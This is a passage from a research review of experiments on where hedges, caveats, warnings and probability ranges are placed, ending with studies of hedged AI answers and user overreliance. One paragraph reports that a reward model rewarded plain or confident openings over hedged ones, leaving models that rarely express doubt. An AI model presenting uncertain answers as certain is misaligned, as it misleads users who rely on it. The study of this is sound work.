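| Link to table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Tooltip | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

Changing the measure to meet the objection raised every score but barely changed the comparison between formats. Brackets beat no range by 34 points on the old measure and 31 on the new one, and the link and the tooltip were level on both. The new measure also has a flaw, because a reader who thinks "likely" means exactly 79% scores 100%, even though the word is far less precise than that. The last column avoids both problems because it uses only the best estimate, and brackets also score highest there.

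The link and the tooltip did badly because most people did not use them. Only 47% of people with the link opened the table, and they did so for an average of two statements out of eight. Across the whole group, that is about one statement in eight, the same rate as in the international climate study. In a pilot, only 4 of 12 people had noticed the tooltip, so the researchers added instructions pointing it out, but still only 46% reported using it. People who used the link or the tooltip at least once did better than the rest of their groups, with overlaps of 44% and 49% on the original measure, but they chose to look and may have been more careful readers to begin with.

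The experiment cannot separate the effect of position from that of visibility, because the bracketed range was both inside the sentence and visible without any effort, while the other two formats hid it until the reader did something. No group saw the range in plain view but outside the sentence, such as in a footnote or a panel like the key to a weather forecast. The result is strong evidence against making readers take an extra step to see a number, but it doesn't show whether the number has to be inside the sentence.

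The pull towards 50% was also weaker here than in the climate studies. It appeared for the two "very" terms, but the average estimates for "unlikely" and "likely" were 29% and 73%, both inside the official ranges and slightly further from 50% than their midpoints. How far readers shift a probability word towards 50% therefore seems to depend on how extreme a meaning the organisation has assigned to it.

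People had more trouble with negative words in every format. Their best estimates varied more for "unlikely" (standard deviation of 21 points) than for "likely" (13 points). An assistant can usually choose a positive word instead, because "this is probably right" can express the same degree of doubt as "this is unlikely to be wrong."

### Whether the number needs the word

Putting an official range in brackets creates a new ambiguity. Mandel and Irwin imagine an analyst who writes that an attack next week is "likely [55%–80%]". The brackets define "likely" in general, but a reader could easily take them as the analyst's estimate for this attack. The analyst's estimate might be 75–85%, which spans two terms on the scale.

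The same could happen with the library example, where the opening date has a 70% chance of being right. In "The library probably (55–80%) opened in 1931", the range could define "probably" or express the assistant's uncertainty about 1931. Budescu's recommendations to the IPCC would reduce the problem. He wants a range beside the word every time and would let authors narrow it when their evidence allows, as in "likely (65–75%)".

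Mandel and Irwin suggest dropping the probability word and giving only the numeric range. In another experiment, they gave 1,202 people a fictional intelligence forecast that used NATO's probability scale, with words alone, words plus ranges, or ranges alone. Estimates matched the scale better in both groups that saw ranges, and adding the word to the range brought no further benefit. In the words-only group, the median estimate was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", although everyone had looked at NATO's list of terms moments earlier. The word "half" may have prompted some of the 50% answers, because the forecast concerned the chance that half of a group of civilians would survive or die.

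A probability word can also distort how people read the number beside it. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who read that a side effect was "very common" estimated its probability at 75% on average, while those who read "very common, 40 out of 100" estimated it at 54%. Adding the number halved the typical error, from 36 points to 18, but people still overestimated the probability by 14 points on average, perhaps because "very common" suggested more than 40%.

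### "Unlikely (20%)" and "20% (unlikely)"

If the word affects how people interpret the number, their order may matter. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018) tested this in *Understanding 'Unlikely (20% Likelihood)' or '20% Likelihood (Unlikely)' Outcomes* by comparing two versions that differed only in whether the word or the number came first.

In the "which outcome" task, people see a chart of how often various outcomes have occurred, such as the distances that past floods reached, and complete a sentence like "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". Many fill in a distance greater than any on the chart. They treat "unlikely" as describing something that has never happened, when the speaker may have meant a 20% chance. Psychologists call this the extremity effect, and it doesn't appear when the sentence gives the probability only as a number.

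Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, report that the effect persists with "unlikely (20% likelihood)" but almost disappears with "20% likelihood (unlikely)". They suggest that "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening. A reader who sees the word first may decide the event won't happen before reaching the number.

An earlier conference paper, *'Unlikely' Outcomes Might Never Occur, But What About 'Unlikely (20% Chance)' Outcomes?*, also found extreme answers when the number followed the word, but people who saw that format gave more accurate estimates than people who saw the number alone. The task shows that order can change how people understand a phrase, but it doesn't establish that one order is more accurate in general.

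Jenkins and colleagues also tested how the order of the word and the number affects a forecaster's reputation. They showed 291 people a volcanologist's forecast of whether lava would reach 3.5 km from a volcano. The forecast gave the chance as "unlikely", "20% likelihood", "unlikely (20% likelihood)" or "20% likelihood (unlikely)". The lava then went further than 3.5 km. The volcanologist lost credibility in every format, most with "unlikely" alone and least with "20% likelihood" alone. "Unlikely (20% likelihood)" did reliably worse than the number alone. People rated the forecast as reliably more correct when it said "20% likelihood (unlikely)" than when it said only "unlikely".

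The reputation result favours putting the number first, and the researchers see it as clear evidence that order matters. But they report significant differences only between each combination and a plain word or number, not between the two combinations, so this result is weaker evidence about order than the flood task.

The credibility advantage of numbers over words is also narrow. In *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, format affected credibility only after an event with a low stated probability had happened. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, also found that numbers helped in that case, but words did better when the unlikely event did not happen, and numbers had no advantage for high-probability forecasts. An event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times in five, so a forecaster who writes "unlikely" would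 gain credibility from the word more often than lose it, though each loss could be larger.

### Why Directive 203 keeps likelihood and confidence apart

Directive 203 has one rule explicitly about where hedges go. Analysts may state both how likely an event is and how confident they are in that judgement, but they "must not combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood" in the same sentence.

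Likelihood is the chance that something will happen. Confidence describes how good the basis for that judgement is, including the quality and quantity of the sources. The same likelihood can be given with high or low confidence. Someone about to toss an ordinary coin can say with high confidence that heads has a 50% chance. If asked to predict a chess match between two players they know nothing about, they might also say 50%, but with low confidence, because one good piece of information could change the figure completely.

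The rule came from readers' complaints rather than an experiment. According to the National Intelligence University, senior officials were confused by assessments that stated likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director at ODNI, told the people writing the president's daily briefing to separate them, and the 2015 version of the Directive applied this rule to all the agencies. A compliant example is "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have moderate confidence in this judgment". "Probably" is an inline hedge, and the second sentence is a closing hedge that identifies the judgement it covers.

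Agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018, and analysts still disagreed about what a confidence level added. The university's paper describes a deeper difficulty, which is that the same evidence supports both the probability and the confidence level. An analyst who writes "Sylvania almost certainly will invade" and then "We have low confidence in this judgment" follows the rule but makes no sense, because such poor evidence gives no grounds for "almost certainly".

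Likelihood and confidence are even harder to separate when an assistant describes the past. A library either opened in 1931 or it didn't, so a 70% chance can only reflect the state of the evidence. "I'm fairly confident that it probably opened in 1931" makes the reader work out whether "fairly confident" strengthens or weakens "probably". Splitting the claim into two sentences would help, but a single well-chosen hedge would be clearer.

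### Understanding a hedge and acting on it

Most of these experiments measured whether readers understood the hedge, not whether they relied on the claim. Wintle and colleagues asked, "What do you think the authors mean by 'likely'?" A reader can answer that correctly and still think the authors are wrong. The question also directs attention to the hedge, whereas someone skimming an AI answer for a date may never notice it. Anyone who saw the range in brackets could also copy it, so a high score partly reflects the number being visible.

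Better understanding could still change what people do. A reader might print the library's opening date in a leaflet only if it has at least a 65% chance of being right. If the assistant writes "likely" to mean 70%, but the reader takes it to mean 54%, as the average American in the 2012 survey did, the reader will leave out a date they would have printed had the sentence included "70%". The few decisions that researchers have measured show little sign that real readers apply thresholds like this.

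After the failed lava forecast, Jenkins and colleagues asked people again whether to evacuate a city near the volcano. The forecast's format had no detectable effect on how their decisions changed. Many explained that it was better to be safe than sorry, though the city was imaginary and evacuating it had no real consequences for them. In two further experiments, on fires and floods, people offered to pay more for home insurance after the disaster, but the format again made no overall difference.

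These were hypothetical choices about dangerous events, where caution can outweigh small differences in wording. Collins and Mandel offer another reason why clearer probabilities might not change decisions. In their second experiment, words conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than a probability, and numbers did the reverse. A reader deciding whether to use a date may get more guidance from "probably not" than from "30%", even while misjudging how likely the date is to be correct.

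## Keys, caveats and warnings set apart from the claim

Most people who had to click a link or hover over a word to see its probability range never did. A key beside a forecast or a note under an article needs no click, but readers may still miss it, connect it to the wrong thing, or understand it and carry on as before.

Each failure needs a different remedy. Suppose 100 people read the answer about the library, with a note underneath warning that the opening date is uncertain. Sixty notice the note, 40 of those realise that it concerns the date, and 20 of those check the date before printing it in a leaflet. If moving the note got all 100 to notice it, and the same proportions then understood it and acted on it, about 33 would check. If nobody who understood the note acted on it, moving it would not lead anyone to check. So it matters which step a study measured.

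### A temperature range mistaken for a day's high and low

Savelli and Joslyn (2013), in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users*, gave people forecasts of the daytime high and nighttime low, each with a predictive interval, a range that should contain the actual temperature with 80% probability. One version showed the interval as a bracket with the best single forecast in the middle, and a prominent key explained each number.

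In *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021), the same researchers, Joslyn and Savelli, look back on these experiments and report that 36% of participants took the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the nighttime low. They found this by accident, when they asked for the most likely temperature and some people gave a number from the end of the bracket instead of the middle. These participants had seen the range but mistook a statement about uncertainty for a firm forecast of two temperatures, which the researchers call a deterministic construal error.

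Suppose the forecast for the nighttime low is 36°F, with an 80% interval from 31°F to 41°F. If the remaining 20% splits evenly between the two ends, the low has a 10% chance of falling below 31°F. Someone who mistakes 31°F for the forecast low will expect a frost, although the best forecast is four degrees above freezing. In the experiments, this misreading affected decisions about issuing freeze and heat warnings, though overall people decided about as well with the bracket as with text.

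The researchers tried one repair after another:

| Format | Result |
|---|---|
| Bracket with a prominent key | 36% misread the range |
| Broken lines instead of solid ones | About the same error rate |
| Bar with blurred, transparent ends | About the same error rate |
| Bracket turned so that the best forecast came first | About the same error rate |
| Key moved inside the forecast graphic | About the same error rate |
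| Added line joining the day's high and the night's low | People still made the error |
| Best forecast with a plus/minus figure | People still made the error |
| Text with no graphic | 94% identified the high and low correctly |

Of these, moving the key inside the graphic is the closest to a test of placement, and it made no difference. The error nearly disappeared in the text version, which also had the key, so the improvement came from dropping the picture. Joslyn and Savelli suspect that people who think they recognise a picture ignore the key, wherever it is. *Decision making with visualizations*, a 2018 review, describes the same mistake with error bars and gives a similar explanation, that the bars may have matched a pattern of highs and lows that readers already had in memory.

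Overlooking the key can't fully explain the errors, though. In a later experiment, the experimenter read the key aloud to everyone at the start, and the errors did not fall. People did misread the bracket less often once they had used it to answer questions.

Explanations that rule out a specific mistake have had some success. The cone on a hurricane map shows where the storm might go, but many people think a widening cone means the storm is growing. Fewer made this error after reading that the cone's width "tells you nothing about the size or intensity of the storm". Fewer people also misunderstood "70% chance of rain" when the forecast added "30% chance of no rain". The method isn't reliable, since the line joining the high and the low had the same purpose and failed.

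Experts make these errors as well. Joslyn and Savelli cite a study in which a third of professional weather forecasters read stronger colour on a rainfall chart as more rain, when it meant a higher chance of rain. People also make this kind of error without a chart. In a German survey, most people took a 30% chance of rain to mean rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. A reader could similarly take a box reading "Confidence: 70%" under the library answer to mean that 70% of the answer is correct.

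A separate statement of doubt can still change what people do. In the *Uncertain About Uncertainty* experiments, people allocated resources using forecasts of nighttime lows, and they chose more cautiously when they learned that the forecasters were less confident. When a graphic also showed the spread of possible temperatures, people used both kinds of information, but the spread had more influence. These statements may have succeeded where the bracket failed because "less sure" is hard to mistake for a temperature.

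### Doubt about a number in a news text

Stating the doubt in ordinary text avoids the problem of misread pictures, but readers might stop trusting the number or whoever published it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* by having 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone saw an estimate from an official report, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group saw only the estimate, while another also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". The rest read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower".

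Participants then gave ratings on seven-point scales:

| Average rating | Estimate only | Estimate and range | Estimate and sentence of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

People noticed both additions, but only the sentence reliably lowered trust. Trust in the number fell by a full point, and trust in the writers fell by about a third of a point.

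The inline range and the closing sentence gave different information, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of placement. The range put the possible error at about 5% either way, while the sentence gave no figure. In a second experiment, the researchers halved or doubled the range and changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". Neither change reliably affected how uncertain the number seemed. Readers apparently noticed the doubt but took little account of its size. This time the sentence did not reliably reduce trust in the source.

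Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) studied the same question during the COVID-19 pandemic in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, which reports two studies, the first with 10,519 people. Saying that uncertainty existed, without giving numbers, again lowered trust in the information more than giving a range did. It lowered trust in the source in only one of the studies. Kerr and colleagues advise against replacing a known range with a general remark that there is "some uncertainty".

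The same advice would suit an assistant that can estimate its error. "The opening year could be off by one or two" gives a reader more usable information than "this is uncertain", even when both appear in the same place. But these ratings measure trust, which is an attitude, and do not show whether anyone would have stopped quoting the unemployment figure.

### Can a closing caveat soften a flat headline?

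Science news often makes a firm claim in the headline and qualifies it near the end, if at all. Only 62 of 428 British health press releases from 2011, and 107 of the 607 news stories that followed, carried a suitable caveat. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) cite these figures in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* and suggest that writers fear caveats will confuse or bore readers.

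In the first experiment, people read nine short stories with headlines such as "Extra testosterone reduces empathy". Some stories had no caveat, some ended with a general caveat that the scientists wanted more research before generalising, and some added a specific reason, such as the study's task being quite simple. The 83 people who judged the researchers' confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 rated it 13.6 points lower after a general caveat and 18.9 points lower after a specific one. The caveats made no detectable difference to how interesting another group found the stories.

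A caveat at the end can therefore change the impression left by an unhedged headline, at least for people who read the caveat. The researchers showed each story one block at a time, with the caveat in the last block, and discarded answers from anyone who failed a memory question about the story. Participants could not stop after the headline, as readers of a news site can. Because this design largely ensured that they noticed the caveat, the experiment tested whether they understood it.

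The question was also about the researchers, not about testosterone. A reader might still believe that testosterone reduces empathy, even after concluding that the scientists are cautious.

Another of their experiments suggests that people can react to a caveat without connecting it to any particular weakness. The experimenters wrote nonsense caveats, one of which opened with "One caveat to the findings" and then reported only that testosterone had also made a certain brain area more active. This does not limit the claim about empathy, yet such caveats lowered the researchers' perceived confidence by 6.3 points. The same facts had no detectable effect when the text introduced them as an exciting development.

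Bott and colleagues conclude that writers should include a caveat even if many readers won't understand it. That is reasonable if the aim is to convey general caution, but less so if readers need to know which claim to doubt, because someone who has noticed only the word "caveat" can't tell. An assistant that ended its answers with an irrelevant limitation might similarly lower users' confidence in the whole answer.

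Writers can instead hedge the headline itself. Bott and colleagues describe earlier work in which Adams and colleagues found that words such as "may" in a headline changed whether readers thought one thing caused another. In their last experiment, Bott and colleagues gave 29 journalism students 16 press releases, varying both whether the headline and main claim were firm or hedged and whether a caveat followed. Neither change had a detectable effect, but the students judged only whether each release was newsworthy. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether adding a caveat corrects a firm headline as well as putting "may" in the headline would.

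Bott and colleagues point out that people soon forget the details of a text and keep its gist, so readers may remember a hedge in the headline longer than a caveat at the end. But a caveat has room to explain why the claim is doubtful, which the word "may" does not. Bott and colleagues see little harm in using both, since the caveat could explain the hedge. They did not test memory or behaviour.

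A caveat can also be lost when someone rewrites the text. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) compared 996 press releases with 1,250 news stories. The odds that a story contained a caveat were more than nine times as high when the press release had one, and journalists were no less likely to cover those releases. This was a correlation, and journalists may have added their own caveats to the same kinds of research. Adams and colleagues later ran a trial with press releases, but most of its findings were also observational, according to Medical Xpress (2019), and it could not show any effect on public health.

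### Warnings before and after instructions

Product warnings allow a stricter test, because researchers can watch whether people obey them. Wogalter and colleagues (1987) had people mix chemicals using written instructions. A warning to wear protective equipment appeared either before or after the instructions, and more people complied when it came first.

A warning at the end may come too late, since someone who follows the steps while reading could mix the chemicals before reaching it. The same could happen with an AI answer that gives a command to type, followed by a warning that the command may be wrong. A reader who wants a date for a leaflet is in less danger, because they will read a hedge two sentences later before the leaflet goes to print.

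People may not read a warning even when it comes first. The University Record's *Product warning labels* describes experiments by a researcher named Frantz with labels for a mock drain cleaner and a wood sealant. Frantz found that people scan the label for the part that helps them do the job and filter out the rest, whereas guidelines on where to put warnings had assumed that people look for safety information. If so, the best place for a warning is inside the step it concerns, and a separate safety section may go unread whether it comes before or after the directions.

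Occupational Health & Safety's *Why Warnings Fail* (2004) is sceptical of the search for an ideal format. It describes the laboratory findings as conflicting and says there is little evidence from real use that a standard format matters. It argues that warnings mostly fail because users don't notice them, don't think about risk at all, or don't think the precaution is worth taking. Position could help users notice a warning, but it would do much less for someone who has read it and decided the precaution isn't worth the trouble.

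### Advertising labels that readers miss

Native advertising is paid content made to look like the articles around it, so readers depend on a label to identify it. Wojdynski and Evans (2016) tested where the label should go. The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes their first experiment, which used twelve versions of an advertisement. The label had one of four wordings and appeared at the top, middle or bottom of the page. More people recognised the advertisement when the label was in the middle or at the bottom than at the top.

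The analysis linked the effect of position on recognition to whether people had looked at the label. Eye-tracking showed that 40% of readers looked at a label at the top, 90% at one in the middle and 60% at one at the bottom, according to Netimperative, a marketing news site. However, the middle label was in an outlined box within the story, and a box may attract attention wherever it is placed.

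These results seem to contradict the chemistry experiment, where the earlier position worked better, probably because the first thing on a page isn't always the first thing people read. People about to mix chemicals read the instructions from the beginning, so they see the warning, but people opening a web page may go straight to the headline or the story and skip the label above it. Both results fit the idea that a notice works best where the reader is already looking for something else, which in an AI answer would be beside the date, the dosage or the command.

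Readers can notice a label without understanding it, and the wording affects whether they do understand. Readers were seven times more likely to identify an article as paid content when the label said "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it said "brand voice" or "presented by". Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017) point out that many people who notice the word "sponsored" don't realise it means someone paid for the content. Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* describes a later experiment by the same researchers, in which readers were more likely to recognise paid content when the label was both prominent and explicit.

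Recognition also lowered people's opinions of the brand and the publisher in general. This is evidence that the label affected attitudes, but it doesn't show whether readers relied less on the advertisement's claims.

### "Past performance does not guarantee future results"

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, requires a warning like this in advertisements that quote a mutual fund's past returns. The warning matters because investors favour funds with high past returns, although past returns predict little, if anything, about future ones. In *Worthless Warnings*, Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010) tested whether the warning works. According to CBS News' *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?*, they showed people advertisements for high-performing funds, some with no disclaimer and others with disclaimers of varying prominence. They then asked how likely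 people were to invest and what returns they expected.

The standard disclaimer did not reduce either one. Two of the researchers, Palmiter and Taha, argued in *Mutual Fund Performance Advertising* (2012) that the SEC should at least require a stronger warning that high returns from actively managed funds generally do not persist. *No Guarantee* (USC Marshall School of Business, 2021) reports that a later study in the *Journal of Public Policy & Marketing* also found the required disclosure ineffective against the bias towards past returns.

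Mercer and colleagues found that the disclaimer reduced neither people's willingness to invest nor the returns they expected. If people had accepted that past returns were a poor guide but invested anyway, perhaps because they liked the fund's name, their expected returns should still have fallen. So people either overlooked the disclaimer or read it and saw no reason to change their forecast.

The wording makes the second explanation plausible. "Past performance does not guarantee future results" would be true even if past returns predicted future ones very well, so an investor can agree with it and still reasonably expect high returns. The stronger warning directly contradicts that expectation. A standing notice that an AI system can make mistakes has the same weakness as the milder warning, because it is true whether the system errs once in ten answers or once in ten thousand.

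Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton note in *Resisting the Lure of Past Performance* that investors outside the laboratory still tend to choose funds by their past returns despite the required warnings, while paying as much as $100 billion a year in fees. We can't tell from this how many of them read the warning. Better placement would help those who missed it, but those who read it and still expect last year's returns need a warning that is worded differently.

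## Experiments with AI answers that open with a hedge

A hedge that opens an AI answer is harder to miss than a notice at the foot of the screen, because the reader has to get past it to reach the claim. The main experiments on verbal hedges in AI answers put the hedge at the start and show that it changes what people do, but none compared it with the same hedge placed later.

### "I'm not sure, but" on medical questions

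Kim and colleagues gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer without help. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search engine called "AI system A", with links to sources. Everyone could also search the web. The researchers took the answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, edited them lightly and chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong.

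One of the three AI groups saw no hedges. Another saw a first-person hedge on half of the answers, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the third saw an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The hedged answers were chosen at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

| | No hedges | First-person hedge on half | Impersonal hedge on half | No AI |
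|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges reliably lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but by amounts that could be due to chance. The group without AI was slightly more accurate than any other group, which is less surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

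The hedges were placed at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They still improved accuracy, probably because people were able to check the answers and the hedges gave them a reason to. In the first-person group, 34% said they had used their own web search when the answer had a hedge, against 23% when it didn't. The share who said they had relied on the AI's answer fell from 73% without a hedge to 57% with one.

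Kim and colleagues also ran an exploratory analysis that separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The table gives the share of people's final answers that were correct.

| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |
| Group with no hedges | 88.5% | – | 33.0% | – |

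When the AI was wrong, a first-person hedge raised users' accuracy by about 8 points, and when the AI was right, it lowered their accuracy by 3. An impersonal hedge raised accuracy by 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 12 when the AI was right. Hedges therefore reduced overreliance but increased underreliance somewhat. Some overreliance remained even with a hedge. On the questions the AI got wrong, people with no AI answered 65% correctly, more than either group that saw a hedge.

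Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right with probability *p* and the hedge still falls at random, then:

change in accuracy from a first-person hedge = (1 − p) × 8.4 − p × 3.0

A first-person hedge added at random has no net effect on users' accuracy when the AI is right about 74% of the time. For an impersonal hedge, the break-even point is about 57%. If the AI were right 90% of the time, a random first-person hedge would lower users' accuracy by about 2 points and an impersonal one by about 9. This calculation is rough, because the estimates are uncertain and people might treat a more accurate AI differently. But it suggests that the benefit in this experiment depended on an unusually inaccurate AI.

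### The "Yes" that the hedge replaced

The unhedged answers all began with "Yes" or "No". To make the hedged versions, the researchers replaced that first word with the hedge. For example, if the question were whether a library opened before 1935, the unhedged answer would begin "Yes, the library opened in 1931", and the hedged answer would begin "I'm not sure, but it seems like the library opened in 1931."

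The second answer opens with doubt, adds "it seems like", which weakens the claim itself, and omits the "Yes". Kim and colleagues describe the hedge as the only difference between the versions, but omitting the "Yes" could lower agreement by itself, because a "Yes" sounds sure and gives even a hurried reader the answer without any need to work it out.

| | With a flat "Yes" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
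| No hedge | "Yes, the library opened in 1931." | "The library opened in 1931." |
| Opening hedge | "I'm not sure, but yes, the library opened in 1931." | "I'm not sure, but it seems like the library opened in 1931." |

The experiment compared only the top-left and bottom-right versions. Researchers would need the other two to separate the effect of adding the hedge from the effect of removing the "Yes". To test placement, they would also need a version that keeps the verdict and moves the doubt to the end, such as "Yes, the library opened in 1931, but I'm not sure". The experiment is good evidence that replacing an unhedged verdict with an opening hedge makes people more careful, but it provides no evidence that the same hedge would have less effect at the end.

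The links may also have mattered. Citations can raise trust, sometimes too much, while expressions of doubt may make people more cautious. Sohn, Hong and Park ran a pilot study that combined them because researchers knew little about how they interact.

### First-person and impersonal hedges

Kim and colleagues conclude that a hedge's perspective matters, but their evidence is mixed. The two hedged groups did not differ reliably from each other in agreement or accuracy. The clear difference was in willingness to use the system, which was lower with first-person hedges.

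The impersonal hedge even seems the better signal about a particular answer when hedged and unhedged answers are compared within each group. In the impersonal group, agreement was 84.7% on unhedged answers and 70.9% on hedged ones. In the first-person group it was 79.5% and 73.4%, a gap that could be due to chance. The first-person group was instead more accurate on both kinds of answer, with 74% correct on unhedged answers and 76% on hedged ones, compared with 64% for people who never saw a hedge.

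One possible explanation is that people read "I'm not sure" as a comment on the system and "It's not clear" as a comment on the question. When the researchers asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group cited limitations of the AI, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group was more likely to mention conflicting information or a hard question (52% compared with 41%). The experiment was not designed to test this explanation, but if it is right, a first-person opening hedge works partly like a disclaimer, because it also makes people doubt answers that have no hedge.

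The marketing studies described earlier found that personal hedges such as "in my opinion" were more persuasive than general ones, whereas here the first-person hedge made people less likely to agree. Kim and colleagues suggest that people engage more with a message in the first person, whatever it says, so the first person strengthens a warning as well as a recommendation. If so, "I'm certain" could be riskier than an impersonal expression of confidence. *Framing the Machine*, a student project by Jacobsen, Hansen and Argot at Aalborg University, similarly concludes that using "I" or expressing uncertainty can affect how people act on information from AI.

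Kim and colleagues had also worried that hedges could backfire by making the system seem more honest or human, and so more trustworthy. But participants rated its trustworthiness and human-likeness about the same with and without hedges.

### How people react to the opening words alone

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested opening phrases without the answers that would follow. They showed 25 people trivia questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening words of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I think it's…". Participants chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. The researchers took the phrases from the most common expressions of certainty and doubt produced by nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families.

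People relied on Marvin 89% of the time when its answers opened confidently, as in "I'm sure it's", 86% when they opened plainly, as in "The answer is", and 10% when they opened with doubt. People seemed to treat an answer with no hedge as almost as certain as a confident one.

| Opening words | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
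| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

Each person accounts for four percentage points, so small gaps mean little. But 11 more people relied on "likely" than on "probable", even though the two words mean nearly the same thing.

The 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" is far below the 73% agreement with first-person hedged answers in the medical experiment. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. In the medical experiment, 58% of answers matched the AI's even in the group without AI. The people with AI also saw a full answer with supporting text, whereas Marvin's players saw only the hedge and could look up the answer without penalty. The 4% reflects how people interpret the phrase when they have nothing else to go on, so it can't be used to predict how many users would check a real answer.

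Zhou and colleagues then ran 50-round games in which three new groups of 25 people saw Marvin's full answers and got feedback after each choice. Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. In the first group, confident phrases always came with right answers and doubtful phrases with wrong ones, and people chose correctly 97% of the time.

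The second group saw confident phrases on five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They averaged 76% in the early rounds and only 86% later, when the phrasing again matched whether the answers were right. The third group instead saw needless hedges on five right answers. Their early average was lower, at 66%, but it rose to 98% once those hedges stopped. In this game, misplaced confidence did more lasting damage than needless hedging.

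The researchers also looked at why models rarely hedged unless asked to. Developers often train models with a reward model, a program that scores answers to imitate human preferences. One publicly available reward model gave plain openings, which people had treated as nearly certain, an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for confident openings and −1.86 for doubtful ones. In the human ratings used to train it, people rejected hedged texts slightly more often than they chose them.

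### Newer models and other languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou used the Rel-A.I. method to repeat the opening-phrase task with phrases from newer models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and gave each person 30 questions in that language and 30 in English. People again saw only the start of each reply.

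The work confirmed that people rely heavily on confident openings, though at 66% in English, less than in the earlier study. The same bilingual people relied more on openings in Japanese than in English, whatever degree of certainty or doubt the openings expressed, so Japanese hedges discouraged reliance less. Hedges are common in ordinary Japanese, which may be why readers discount them. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to express its certainty, it did so weakly in 59% of its Japanese answers but only about 4% of its English ones.

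Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk of relying on a confident but wrong answer by multiplying how often people relied on confident openings by how often the model's confident answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, this gave about 7% in English (0.66 × 0.11) and 12% in Japanese (0.79 × 0.15). The calculation assumes that people rely on a confident answer equally often whether it is right or wrong. That assumption fits a task where they never see the answer, but it may not hold when they can judge it.

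*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* used hedges written by GPT-5 mini. Seven to ten native speakers of each of seven languages read correct answers with different hedges and gave a probability range for how confident the AI seemed in each answer. Japanese speakers gave lower probabilities for the most confident phrases than speakers of the other six languages did.

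The two studies measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the heavier reliance on Japanese phrases. A reader can think a model sounds only fairly confident and still rely on it. The groups were also small and saw different phrases. Both results suggest that an assistant can't expect a translated English hedge to have the same effect, wherever the hedge appears in the answer.

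### What the model knows and what readers infer

The probability a language model assigns to an answer, compared with the alternatives, gives some information about whether the answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that information reaches readers. Its 301 participants saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was right.

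In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations. On multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated how often the AI was right. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, they were more confident in the right one only about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time.

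In the second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations that the models had written on instruction to sound "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Each explanation opened with that phrase, as in "I am not sure that the answer is [A] because". Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. The explanations also came in three lengths:

- a long version, with a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model
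- a short version, with a median of 24 to 34 words
- the hedge and the answer alone, in about nine words

People were more confident in the AI's answer when the explanation was longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A long explanation may therefore weaken the effect of an opening hedge.

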